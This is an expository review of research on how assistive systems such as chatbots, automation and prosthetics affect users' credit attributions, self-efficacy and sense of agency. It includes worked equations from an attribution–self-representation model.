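# Overreliance on assistive systems and the loss of user agency

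## What assistance, credit and agency mean

An assistive system is any tool that supplies part of what a task demands. Examples include a rehabilitation robot that guides a patient's arm towards a target, a video game that quietly steadies a player's aim, and a chatbot that works out the next line of a calculation. Such tools let people do things they could not yet do alone, or finish tasks faster. They can also make it harder for people to judge how much of a success was their own. Users who misjudge this may rely on a system more than its accuracy or their own long-term interest justifies, which researchers call overreliance. They may also lose some of their agency, meaning their actual capacity to choose, act and succeed by their own direction.

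Suppose a student prepares for a statistics exam with a chatbot. She writes the first step of a problem and asks whether it is right. The chatbot corrects a sign and hints at the next formula, and she finishes the calculation. After twenty problems she has twenty correct answers but no record of which parts of the work were hers and which were the chatbot's. She will still form a view of how much she did herself, probably without noticing.

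The chatbot's help made the student's success more likely, and how much of that success she credits to herself shapes her belief about what she can do. That belief affects how hard she tries at the next problem and how long she works on it before asking for a hint. Her effort determines how much real practice she gets, which largely determines how she does in the exam, where she has no chatbot. Any of these links can fail. For instance, she might give the chatbot most of the credit and still feel perfectly capable. Psychologists studied most of these links separately, decades before chatbots existed, and researchers still use their terms.

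### Attribution

An attribution is a person's judgement of what caused an outcome. Fritz Heider, the psychologist who founded this line of research, wrote in 1958 that people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". An internal attribution credits the outcome to one's own ability or effort, while an external one credits it to something else, such as luck, an easy task or a helpful machine.

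This division proved too coarse. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) called Heider's dimension locus and added two more, stability and controllability. A rower who crosses a lake may credit its narrowness, which is stable, or the wind, which may change by tomorrow. Effort and mood both lie within the person and both fluctuate, but they differ in controllability, since people can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to be in a better mood.

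| Perceived cause of a success | Locus | Stability | Can the learner control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude | Internal | Stable | No |
| Temporary effort | Internal | Unstable | Yes |
| Ease of the task | External | Stable | No |
| Chance | External | Unstable | No |

The entries describe how people typically see these causes, but some people see them differently. Weiner and colleagues originally put plain "ability" and "effort" in the grid. Weiner later conceded that these were poor labels, because someone who thinks ability can grow does not see it as fixed, and someone who thinks of herself as a hard worker may see effort as a lasting trait. Statistical studies of how people group causes have mostly found the same three dimensions, but people's ratings on them correlate, so the dimensions are not fully independent.

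Weiner (2018) reviewed the consequences of each dimension. Locus governs pride, so students take little pride in an A when the teacher gives everyone an A. Stability governs expectations of future success. People who guess a coin toss correctly barely raise their estimate of their chances on the next one, while people who succeed at a task of skill raise theirs a good deal. Controllability mainly affects how other people react. They feel anger when someone fails through laziness and sympathy when someone fails through lack of aptitude.

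An assistive system fits awkwardly into this scheme. The chatbot is external to the student, and it is stable for as long as she has access to it. She controls whether she opens it at home but not whether the examiners allow it. If she credits it with her twenty answers, she can reasonably expect to go on succeeding while expecting little of herself alone. She can hold both expectations without conflict until she loses access. Weiner points out that people who succeed at an easy task credit the task. Assistance makes a task easier, so one would expect users who notice the help to credit it.

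Harold Kelley, another founder of attribution research, stated the general rule in the early 1970s. Under his discounting principle, people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when they can see another plausible cause. Twenty correct answers are strong evidence that a student understands the material if she worked alone, but she is right to treat them as weaker evidence if she had a chatbot open. Her understanding and the chatbot's hints may still both have contributed. People tend to overlook this because they often stop looking for other causes once they have found a sufficient one. Discounting also requires that the second cause be visible, so a player who does not know that the game is correcting her aim will not discount her own skill as the cause of her hits.

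### Self-efficacy

Credit affects effort through self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out a particular task. Bandura (1977) introduced the term in *Self-efficacy* and distinguished it from beliefs about outcomes. A student may be sure that using the right formula earns marks and still doubt that she can use it. Self-efficacy is also narrower than general self-confidence, since a person can have it for essays but not for statistics. Bandura argued that, where people have the necessary skills and a reason to act, self-efficacy strongly influences what they attempt, how hard they try and how long they persist when the task gets difficult.

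Bandura named four sources of this belief: one's own performance, watching others, encouragement, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. He ranked one's own performance, or mastery experience, first because it is direct evidence. A student who judges her own ability by watching a classmate has to assume that they are alike. Encouragement involves no experience, so a setback easily undoes its effect. The supporting data came largely from phobia treatment, where avoidance fell more among patients who faced the feared object than among those who imagined it or watched someone else face it.

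*Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) provides stronger evidence that the belief itself matters. Experimenters had phobic participants master increasingly threatening tasks until their self-efficacy reached a preassigned low, medium or high level, then tested what they could do. Performance rose with self-efficacy, both between groups and within the same people as their level changed. But the more confident participants may have done better because they had practised more. A second experiment therefore raised self-efficacy only by having participants watch a model. Performance was again better at the higher level, though participants had presumably also learned some technique by watching. These results on fear may not carry over to statistics problems.

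People gain different amounts of confidence from the same success. Bandura tracked phobic patients task by task and found one man whose confidence consistently exceeded what he had just achieved, and another patient whose confidence fell below it for part of the treatment. These differences depend partly on how people explain their success. Bandura held that successes raise self-efficacy more when people credit skill than when they credit luck or "special external aids", and that the more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to credit something outside themselves. Schunk, who applied the theory to schooling, also lists the amount of outside assistance among the factors people weigh when they judge their own efficacy.

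Bandura's theory does not clearly predict that help lowers self-efficacy, because he also held that success with little effort is a sign of ability and strengthens self-efficacy. When assistance reduces the effort a task takes, a student who notices the help can attribute her ease to it, but one who overlooks it may credit her own talent. Bandura also thought that people could become confident with help from others. The recommended treatment used aids freely at first and then arranged for people to succeed without them.

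### Motivation and helplessness

People who believe they can do something still need a reason to do it. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, separates intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for some separate result. People can also make an extrinsic aim their own, as when a student who dislikes statistics studies it because she wants to be a good nurse. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) reviews research that links both intrinsic motivation and such well-adopted aims to better outcomes in education. It finds more of both where teaching supports three psychological needs: autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice; competence, the sense of being effective; and relatedness, the sense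 of connection with other people. According to Deci and Ryan (2008), both forms of motivation also predict persistence and help most on complex or creative work. An assistive system could support or frustrate these needs. A hint that gets the student past an obstacle may leave her feeling more competent, while a system that chooses the method for her may reduce her autonomy even as her score goes up.

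Learned helplessness is the failure to act when action would work, after experience in which it made no difference. *From helplessness to controllability* traces the idea to an accidental finding at the University of Pennsylvania. Two graduate students had put dogs through 64 trials that paired a tone with a shock. Later the dogs went into a box where they could end a shock by jumping a small hurdle. Untreated dogs learned this very easily, but most of the pre-exposed dogs never did. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* centres its definition on this passivity when control is possible. Researchers then found similar deficits in people after uncontrollable loud tones or unsolvable problems, as *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes. A later version of the theory, which Bandura summarises, added that failure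 does most damage when people attribute it to a cause that is personal, lasting and general. The analogy with assistive systems is only partial, because a chatbot provides successes rather than shocks. In both situations the result can stop depending on what the person or animal does, but the animal experiments do not settle whether that alone makes people passive when the results are good.

### Feeling in control, being in control, and learning

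How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) describes the sense of agency as the feeling of controlling one's actions. On this account, the brain predicts the sensory results of a movement, and the feeling grows stronger when the feedback matches the prediction. If that is right, the feeling depends on the match and does not directly track who did the work, so a machine that produces just what the user intended could leave it intact.

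*Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR* (Butaslac, Deja and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality prototype for people who find it hard to keep up a stretching routine. The headset shows the user's hand further forward than it really is, so the user touches the target sooner with much the same physical movement. The paper proposes that such small successes could make the exercise feel manageable and bring people back to it, but warns that the help could also make it unclear who or what deserves credit, weaken agency or create dependence. The proposal is untested, but it shows that the experience of reaching can differ greatly from the reach itself. People can use tools and still have user agency, the actual capacity to direct what they do. For example, an accountant who leaves the arithmetic to a spreadsheet, and could check it, is still directing the work.

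What people do during practice can similarly differ from what they retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be observed during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Either can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats learned a maze without showing it. They wandered through it for ten days with no reward and made many errors, but when food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had been fed there all along. Conversely, repeating the same thing in one block usually improves immediate performance, but spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term retention.

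Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that learners judge how much they have learned by their performance in practice, and that they sometimes prefer worse practice conditions as a result. The statistics student is in a poor position to judge her learning this way, because her twenty correct answers are performance that came partly from the chatbot. She needs to know her unaided performance, which is the level she reaches without help, preferably some days later.

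### Two errors of credit

The student may credit herself with work the chatbot did, become overconfident and stop practising too soon. Bandura cites a study by Gavriel Salomon in which children who thought themselves very able learners put less effort into media they considered easy, and learned poorly from them. With media they considered difficult, the same belief went with more effort and better learning. A tool that makes statistics feel easy could plausibly lead confident students to put in less effort and learn less.

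Or she may credit the chatbot with work she did herself. Her self-efficacy then stays low even though her skill has grown, and she gives up early or hands over problems she could have solved. Bandura describes how this can reinforce itself, because people who doubt their ability let others exercise control for them and so lose the chance to build the skill they feared they lacked. Beliefs about skill also affect how people assign credit. In *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, Zamfir and Dayan (2022) found that players of an online game took more credit for wins as their estimate of their own skill rose.

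The two errors can look alike to an observer, since in both cases the student keeps the chatbot open and practises less on her own, but they need opposite remedies. Crediting the system is not an error when it did most of the work.

In *The Effects of Performance Aids on Self-Efficacy During Analogical Reasoning*, Walsh (1986) tested the claim that help holds down self-efficacy. Walsh randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to one of four groups that received computer prompts while solving verbal analogies, or to a control group without prompts. Over the hour, the students credited the prompts with a reasonable part of their success, but their self-efficacy generally did not suffer. One short experiment with one kind of prompt cannot show that help never lowers self-efficacy, but it does show that crediting a tool does not always lead people to doubt their own ability.

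There is also not always a true share of credit to check the student's view against. If she could not have solved a problem without the hint, and the hint would have been useless to someone who knew no statistics, the question of what percentage was hers has no good answer. Researchers can instead ask how well she thinks she would do alone, then test her without the chatbot. Her calibration is how closely her estimate matches her measured result.

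## Who seems to be in control when a machine helps

People who succeed with a machine's help can use their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, to decide how much credit to take. Researchers have mostly studied how help affects that feeling in simple tasks, such as steering a dot or tapping a button, where they can set precisely how much of the work the machine does. Help made people feel more in control in some of these experiments and less in others.

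### Two sources of the feeling

The older explanation is the comparator model, in which the sense of agency depends on how well the feedback from an action matches the brain's prediction. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, give the example of tickling. People cannot tickle themselves, on one account because the brain predicts the touch and cancels part of the sensation. If the comparator model fully explained the sense of agency, assistance should reduce it whenever a machine's correction is large enough to detect, because the result then differs from what the person's own command would have produced.

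People can feel in control without having sent any command. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had participants keep still and watch themselves in a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out both arms and made a series of movements. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands. *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan* (2016) concludes from such results that people probably infer their own agency rather than perceive it directly.

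Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, describe one such inference, which they call goal-directed inference. People expect a task to go well when they control it, so when it does go well, they conclude that they were in control. This reasoning fails when something else, such as an assistive system, could have produced the good result. A person who knew about the system and applied Kelley's discounting principle would then claim less control.

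People's sense of control may draw on both internal signals about movement and outside evidence, such as success. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews the cue integration theory, which holds that the brain combines these cues and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.

### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them. For example, participants might rate how much control they felt they had over a dot. But as Wen and colleagues describe in their 2019 review, people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

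The main indirect measure of the sense of agency is intentional binding, the tendency of a voluntary action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they were. In the original method, participants watch a clock whose hand goes round in 2.56 seconds. They press a key when they like, the key causes a beep, and they report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. Researchers compare these reports with baseline reports for a press alone and a beep alone. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, used a beep that followed the press by 250 ms. Relative to the baselines, the press seemed about 7 ms later and the beep about 36 ms earlier, for a total binding of 43 ms. In a quicker version of the method, participants estimate the interval between action and effect, and researchers treat shorter estimates as a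 sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Binding is harder to bias than a rating, but it is noisy and takes many trials to measure. It may also partly reflect the perception that one event caused another, which is not quite the same as feeling in control. The two measures agree in some experiments but not in others, and Bergström (2022) considers it unclear whether they relate to control in the same sense.

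### When help strengthens the feeling

Wen and colleagues set the two processes against each other in an experiment. Seventeen students steered a white dot into a square at one corner of a screen as fast as they could. The dot moved by itself, and each tap of the left or right key turned it by 10 degrees. The researchers delayed the dot's response by 100, 400 or 700 ms to make the link between key and dot less clear. In a random half of the 60 trials, the program also discarded wrong commands. Once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, any key press that would have turned it away had no effect. The students knew only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control. After each trial, they rated their control from 1 to 9.

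Longer delays lowered the students' ratings of control, as the comparator model predicts. But at 400 and 700 ms, the students reported more control with assistance than without it, although the program had discarded 43.5% and 50.4% of their key presses, respectively. They also reached the square sooner with assistance. At 100 ms, the program discarded 31.5% of the presses, and assistance changed neither the ratings nor the time taken. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was on course.

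Wen and colleagues explain the difference by how reliable each cue to control is. With a short delay, people can check each press against its result, so they rely on that comparison, but with a long delay they rely on how well the task is going. The experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Help did not improve performance at 100 ms, so the students had no better result from which to infer more control. It is still striking that losing almost a third of their key presses did not make them feel less in control, even at the delay where comparison should have been easiest.

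A statistical analysis suggested that assistance affected the ratings only through performance, with a coefficient of 0.13 for the indirect effect and 0.00 for the direct effect. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis cannot show that better performance caused the higher ratings, because they measured both rather than manipulating them. Delay also mattered apart from performance, since students with help at 400 ms did at least as well as they did alone at 100 ms but felt less in control.

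The students did not know about the help, so they had no reason to discount their own part. Metcalfe and Greene had reported a similar effect in 2007 in people who knew they were being helped. Their participants used a mouse to slide a box along a track, catching Xs and avoiding Os. In a condition called "magic", the game counted a hit when the box only came near an X. According to Wen and colleagues, players' judgements of their own control followed their scores even when they knew that the improvement came largely from outside. However, better scores in those experiments also went with a steadier mouse, so it is hard to say how much the scores alone affected the judgements.

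Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013), in *Metacognition of agency*, varied players' control and the outcome separately. They disturbed the mouse in some trials, and they made the Xs that players touched explode either every time or only 75% of the time. Players took the explosions into account when they judged their agency. The researchers call this outcome a "non-diagnostic cue" because people can follow it without monitoring their own intentions. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised participants' sense of agency even though they had been told about it. Evidently, knowing about help does not always stop people from taking its results as a sign of their own control.

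### When help weakens the feeling

Experiments on flying and pointing produced the opposite result. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic. At the lowest of four levels of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The system chose the heading at the second level, also set it at the third, and did everything at the fourth while the participant watched. Participants estimated the time between when each command was engaged and when a message reported its outcome. After every nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

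With each step up in automation, the ratings fell and the estimated intervals grew longer, both signs of a weaker sense of agency. Automation affected the interval estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms, but not at the shortest delay, 750 ms. At full automation, participants timed the interval from a light and a sound without acting themselves, which could explain some of the change at that level but not the differences among the three lower levels, where they always pressed the button themselves.

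In this task, people's sense of control matched how much control they actually had. The work was divided into separate steps, and participants could see which ones the system had taken over. Berberian and colleagues did not report whether automation made the manoeuvres more successful, so the experiment does not show how people would have weighed a better result against a smaller role.

Coyle and colleagues tested help that blends into the user's own movement. In their second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to one of two targets. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target at a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9. At the two middle settings, the pull worked only while the person was moving the mouse. At the strongest, the pointer kept moving even if the person stopped. Hitting a target caused a beep, and participants estimated the delay between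 the hit and the beep.

| Help | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

The sense of agency seemed to drop in a single step between mild and medium help, rather than gradually as Coyle and colleagues had expected. Participants' comments after each block suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so noticing it was apparently not enough to weaken their sense of agency. The step is small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations of 70 to 86 ms), and the overall test across the four levels only just reached significance, so the results are weak evidence for exactly where the threshold lies.

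Success may also change how computer assistance affects binding. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control. Binding weakened as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when participants missed the target.

Ueda and colleagues came closest to tracing the whole curve. Sixty adults, in two experiments of 30, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer shrank the tracking error by a fixed proportion, so that at automation level *a* the screen showed

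displayed error = (1 − *a*) × the person's own error.

At 33% automation, a cursor that should have been 30 pixels off target appeared 20 pixels off, and at 100% it stayed on the centre whatever the person did. Negative levels made the error larger. Participants did not know about the automation. They had to keep moving the joystick because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial, they rated both their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

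Ratings of performance kept rising as automation increased. Ratings of control were higher at 33% than with no help, then levelled off. They did not differ significantly from the unaided level at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and fell below it at 95% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues argue that at low levels of automation people could not easily tell the computer's contribution from their own, so the good result had more influence on their sense of control, while near full automation the mismatch between hand and cursor was too obvious to overlook. In support, they found that the sense of agency was lower when the gap between the person's own tracking and the displayed tracking was larger, though they ran this analysis only after seeing the data.

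### Help that arrives with the user's own movement

If users feel less in control because they detect a mismatch, help should do the least harm when it comes just as they were about to act anyway. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) tested this with a simulator of an artificial hand that the wearer works by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder. Twenty people without limb differences closed a virtual gripper to stop an object that began to fall. A motor fed the forces on the gripper back through the cable, so users could feel the robot's help. The robot began to close the gripper between 0 and 600 ms after the slip, with the delay varied in steps of 100 ms, and its help was enough to stop the object even if the person did nothing.

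People's own reactions took a median of 380 ms. Help lowered their agency scores at every delay compared with working alone, but the average loss was smallest at 400 and 500 ms. When help came before a person's usual reaction time, agency rose as the help came closer to that time. Agency appeared to fall again when help came later, though this trend was only marginally significant. The researchers did not test the delays against one another, so the best timing is approximate.

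Most participants could tell that the robot was helping, and some called the well-timed help "natural" and "synchronous". They also thought they performed better with help at every delay, including 600 ms, when it did not reduce how far the objects fell. None of this raised their sense of agency, in contrast to the results of Wen and colleagues. Davis and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, which gave users clear control and let them feel what the gripper was doing, so they had less need to judge their control by the outcome. Well-timed help, at 500 ms, shortened the fall by only 2.5 cm, compared with an average of 25 cm for immediate help.

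A machine can also move the user's body directly. Electrical muscle stimulation makes a muscle contract by sending pulses through electrodes on the skin, so it can move a finger before the user does. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) found that stimulation 160 ms after a visual signal sped up reactions by 80 ms without entirely removing the sense of agency. In a follow-up with more precise equipment, *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021) had 18 people tap a bar when a light came on. Unaided, they took 204 ms on average. When stimulation made them 40 ms faster, 15 of the 18 still placed themselves above the midpoint of a scale from "I did not do it" to "I did it", so most felt the tap was more theirs than not, though not necessarily wholly theirs.

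In the 2021 paper, Kasahara and colleagues then tested what remained after the electrodes came off. Participants had trained with stimulation at one of three times: together with the light, 40 ms ahead of their own reaction, or after it. Only the 40 ms timing left them faster without the device, by about 8 ms, or roughly 4% of a typical reaction. The researchers call this adaptation, meaning motor learning that lasts for minutes, and distinguish it from long-term skill. They believe the sense of agency made the training work. But the three conditions also differed in timing, and muscle contractions close to the natural movement might train people better whatever they feel. In *Primed Action* (2025), Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes sped up reactions while preserving agency by stimulating the brain instead of having the device move the limb.

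### What reconciles the findings

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) compare the flight, dot and tracking experiments and describe the paradox that automation takes control away from people while improving their results. The experiments differ in how clearly people could trace results to their own actions and in how much help improved those results.

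| Experiment | Could people trace results to their own actions? | Did help improve results? | Feeling of control with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 100 ms delay | Fairly easily | No | Unchanged |
| Wen and colleagues, 400 and 700 ms | With difficulty | Yes | Stronger |
| Ueda and colleagues, 33% automation | With difficulty | Yes | Stronger |
| Ueda and colleagues, 95% and above | More easily, as the mismatch was large | Yes | Weaker |
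| Berberian and colleagues | Easily, step by step | Not reported | Weaker |
| Davis and colleagues | Easily, through the harness | Yes, up to 500 ms | Weaker, least so at 400–500 ms |

Better results do not fully explain the feeling of control, because it weakened in the last stretch of automation and with the prosthesis simulator even as results improved. Whether people notice the help does not fully explain it either. Players in the magic condition knew about the help and still claimed control, while Ueda's participants had no warning and still felt a loss of control at 95%. How clearly people can link their actions to the results explains more. When they can tell what their command should have done, a large mismatch weakens their feeling of control even if the outcome is good. When they cannot tell, they judge their control by the outcome. Timing fits this account too, because help that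 coincides with the user's own movement produces little mismatch to detect.

This interpretation combines separate experiments, none of which varied all these factors together. They used different measures, as the increases all come from ratings and Coyle's threshold comes only from binding. The tasks also differ in what people control. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* reports no correlation between how clearly people judged their control over a movement and how clearly they judged their control over its outcome, and argues against treating the two as one thing. People's sense of control may therefore work somewhat differently when a machine moves their finger than when it corrects their cursor.

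People can also feel in control when they have no control at all. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key, and warned them that the system would often stop it regardless of what they did. It did so in 90 of every 105 trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their control at 5.8 in these trials, compared with 6.8 when the key worked. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, the rating rose to 6.1, although the flash was unrelated to stopping it. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating.

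People also make errors in the other direction. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a key-pressing task with a hidden partner. When they believed the partner was a computer, they showed no binding, even in trials where they knew they had caused the tone themselves. Believing a machine is involved may be enough to weaken the feeling of having acted.

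Much of this research comes from engineers who want to keep pilots and drivers engaged, so they treat a strong feeling of control as a goal. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that even an illusion of control could help operators stay alert, though they note that creating one raises ethical questions. A learner needs the feeling to be accurate, because the same illusion would mislead them about their own skill. In Ueda's tracking task, participants at 90% automation reported about as much control as when they worked alone, while the screen showed them only a tenth of their own errors.

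## How credit for a success changes belief in one's own skill

People who feel in control of a success that a machine helped to produce will probably credit some of it to themselves. That credit affects how skilled they think they are, which in turn affects how much credit they take next time. Richard Bentall and colleagues proposed this loop, called the attribution–self-representation cycle, in 2001 in work on persecutory delusions. They argued that people explain each event partly from what they currently believe about themselves, and that each explanation then brings matching beliefs to mind. Older theories of depression had treated the way a person explains events as a fairly fixed trait.

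### The loop as two equations

Zamfir and Dayan wrote the cycle down as a simulated player, or agent, that repeats a game and tries to learn how good it is. Its belief about its own skill is a number, *s*, which starts at 0. The sigmoid function, σ, turns that number into an expected chance of winning:

σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

At *s* = 0 the agent expects to win half the time, and at higher values it expects to win more often.

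After each round, the agent credits the result either to itself or to something else. Its chance of making an internal attribution is

after a win: σ(*β* × (*s* − *x*))

after a loss: 1 − σ(*β* × (*s* − *x*))

*β* sets how strongly belief affects credit, and *x* is the level of belief at which the agent is equally likely to credit itself or something else. Both values can differ between wins and losses. With *β* = 2 and *x* = 0, an agent at *s* = 0 takes credit for half of its wins and blame for half of its losses. At *s* = 0.45, it takes credit for 71% of its wins and blame for 29% of its losses.

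The agent then updates its belief:

*s*(t+1) = *s*(t) + *α* × (*o* − σ(*s*(t)))

The outcome, *o*, is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the part in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. The learning rate, *α*, sets how far the agent moves its belief in response, and is larger for outcomes the agent credits to itself.

In this model, a win can never lower the agent's belief in its skill, because a win counts as 1, which is always higher than the chance of winning the agent expected. Crediting the win to something else only slows or stops the rise. If people work similarly, help does not lower their confidence while they have it, but it can keep that confidence from growing. This fits Walsh's finding that crediting computer prompts generally did not lower students' self-efficacy.

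### Ten helped successes, then ten failures

Suppose three students start at *s* = 0 and each solve ten problems in a row with a chatbot. Ana credits herself every time, with *α* = 0.10. Ben credits the chatbot but still learns a little about himself, with *α* = 0.05. Cleo credits the chatbot and learns nothing about herself, with *α* = 0.

Ana's first success moves her belief from 0 to 0 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.05. Her second moves it to 0.05 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.512), or about 0.099. The steps shrink because each success surprises her less. The students then lose the chatbot and fail ten problems in a row. Because they no longer have help, they all blame themselves, so *α* is 0.10 for every student.

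| | *s* after ten helped successes | Expected chance of success then | After five unaided failures | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*α* = 0.10) | 0.45 | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| Ben (*α* = 0.05) | 0.24 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Cleo (*α* = 0) | 0 | 50% | 44% | 39% |

Ana's confidence takes eight failures to fall back to its starting level, while Cleo's drops below its starting level after one. Ten failures also lower Ana's confidence slightly more than ten successes raised it, because she had come to expect success.

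But Ana may not blame herself for all ten failures. Under the attribution equation, at *s* = 0.45, she would blame herself for a failure only 29% of the time. If she attributed every failure to unusually hard problems, with *α* = 0.05, she would still expect to succeed 54% of the time after all ten. Taking credit for the chatbot's work would have given her a belief in her own skill that also made her more likely to explain away her failures.

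The rates of 0.10 and 0.05 are illustrative values from Zamfir and Dayan's first simulation. Nobody has measured them in chatbot users, so the table shows the direction of the changes but not their likely size.

### When small differences grow

Two people with identical results can end up with different beliefs about their own skill. Zamfir and Dayan ran their first agent 100 times through one fixed sequence of wins and losses. Only the random part of its attributions varied, yet its beliefs diverged between runs. They diverged because new random differences in credit kept changing the agent's belief, which in turn changed how much credit it took later. Early differences don't explain the spread, since the amount of credit an agent took for its first five wins no longer had an effect by about round 90. When the researchers removed the effect of belief on credit, the beliefs diverged less.

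Early luck mattered a great deal with other settings. In the second simulation, the agent learned only from outcomes it attributed to itself, with a learning rate of 0.15, and credit for wins depended very steeply on belief (*β* = 100, *x* = −0.03). At *s* = 0, the agent credits itself with 95% of its wins. If it loses a round and blames itself, its belief falls to −0.075, and by the first equation it then credits itself with only about 1% of its wins. It now learns almost nothing from winning but still blames itself for about half of its losses, so its belief keeps falling. An agent that attributes the same loss to bad luck stays at 0 and continues to take credit for its wins.

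The loop therefore amplifies small differences when belief strongly affects credit and credit strongly affects learning. An assistive system might bring a person closer to both conditions, because they can always credit the system for a success instead of their own skill. A student who doubts herself can give the chatbot all the credit, however well she did. This is a guess from the equations, and no experiment has tested it.

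A third simulation compared ordinary agents with "vulnerable" ones, which learned more from losses they blamed on themselves and became much more likely to blame themselves as their belief in their own skill fell. This weakness stayed hidden while wins and losses were balanced, but during a run of 25 losses at the end, the vulnerable agents' beliefs fell much further. Taking away a helpful system could cause a similar run of losses, and a user's confidence beforehand might give little warning of how they would react.

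### The maze experiment

Zamfir and Dayan then looked for both halves of the loop in people. They paid 122 adults aged 18 to 35 to play an online game in which they steered a red square through a maze to a trophy before time ran out. The maze kept rotating without warning, and the arrow keys rotated with it, so the "up" key always moved the square towards the same side of the maze, wherever that side now was on the screen. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep players winning about half the time. After every second round, players chose whether the result was mainly due to their ability, the maze, the rotations or luck. They then rated their own skill with a slider.

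Players raised their estimates of their own skill more after wins they credited to their ability than after wins they credited to something else, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also lowered their estimates more after losses they blamed on themselves. Higher estimates were in turn linked to taking more credit for wins, even after the researchers allowed for maze difficulty and the accuracy of the player's key presses. Higher estimates also led players to blame themselves less for losses.

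Players also gave the maze more of the credit for a win when a short path made the game easy, and more of the blame for a loss when the path was long. This fits Kelley's discounting principle.

Players learned more from losses than from equally surprising wins. If students do the same, their failures after losing access to a chatbot will cut their confidence faster than the table above suggests.

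The experiment does not prove that taking credit causes belief to rise. Players chose their own explanations, and a round that went smoothly could lead someone both to credit their ability and to rate their skill higher. The models of skill estimates controlled for wins, losses and the day of testing, but not for how well the player had performed in that round. The researchers also had no objective measure of skill, so they could not say whose estimates were too high. They analysed the two halves of the loop separately, so it remains unclear whether the runaway version ever occurs in real people.

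A week later, 92 of the players watched mirror-image replays of their own games, believing they were another person's, and answered the same questions about that person. Both halves of the loop appeared again. Players credited the supposed stranger's ability for wins and excused the stranger's losses even more than they had done for themselves. A wish to protect one's own ego cannot easily explain this. People may simply expect a competent player's wins to come from competence.

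### Learning around a hidden helper

In the maze, features of the game were the other possible explanations for a result besides ability. Hayley Dorfman and colleagues studied something closer to assistance, a hidden character who sometimes changes the result. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 people. Participants repeatedly chose between two options and learned from the results which was better. When they knew that a hidden character sometimes produced good outcomes, they learned less from good outcomes than from bad ones. When the character sometimes produced bad outcomes, the pattern reversed.

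The model behind these experiments resembles Zamfir and Dayan's but replaces the all-or-nothing attribution with a probability. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, write the update as

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × *ψ* × (reward − old estimate)

where *ψ* is the probability that the person's own choice, and not the hidden character, produced the outcome. Participants in their version imagined mining for gold in the Wild West. The better of two mines held gold 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. In some territories a tycoon left extra gold on 30% of trials, and in others a bandit replaced gold with rocks equally often. Participants knew the character and the rate, but not which trials were affected.

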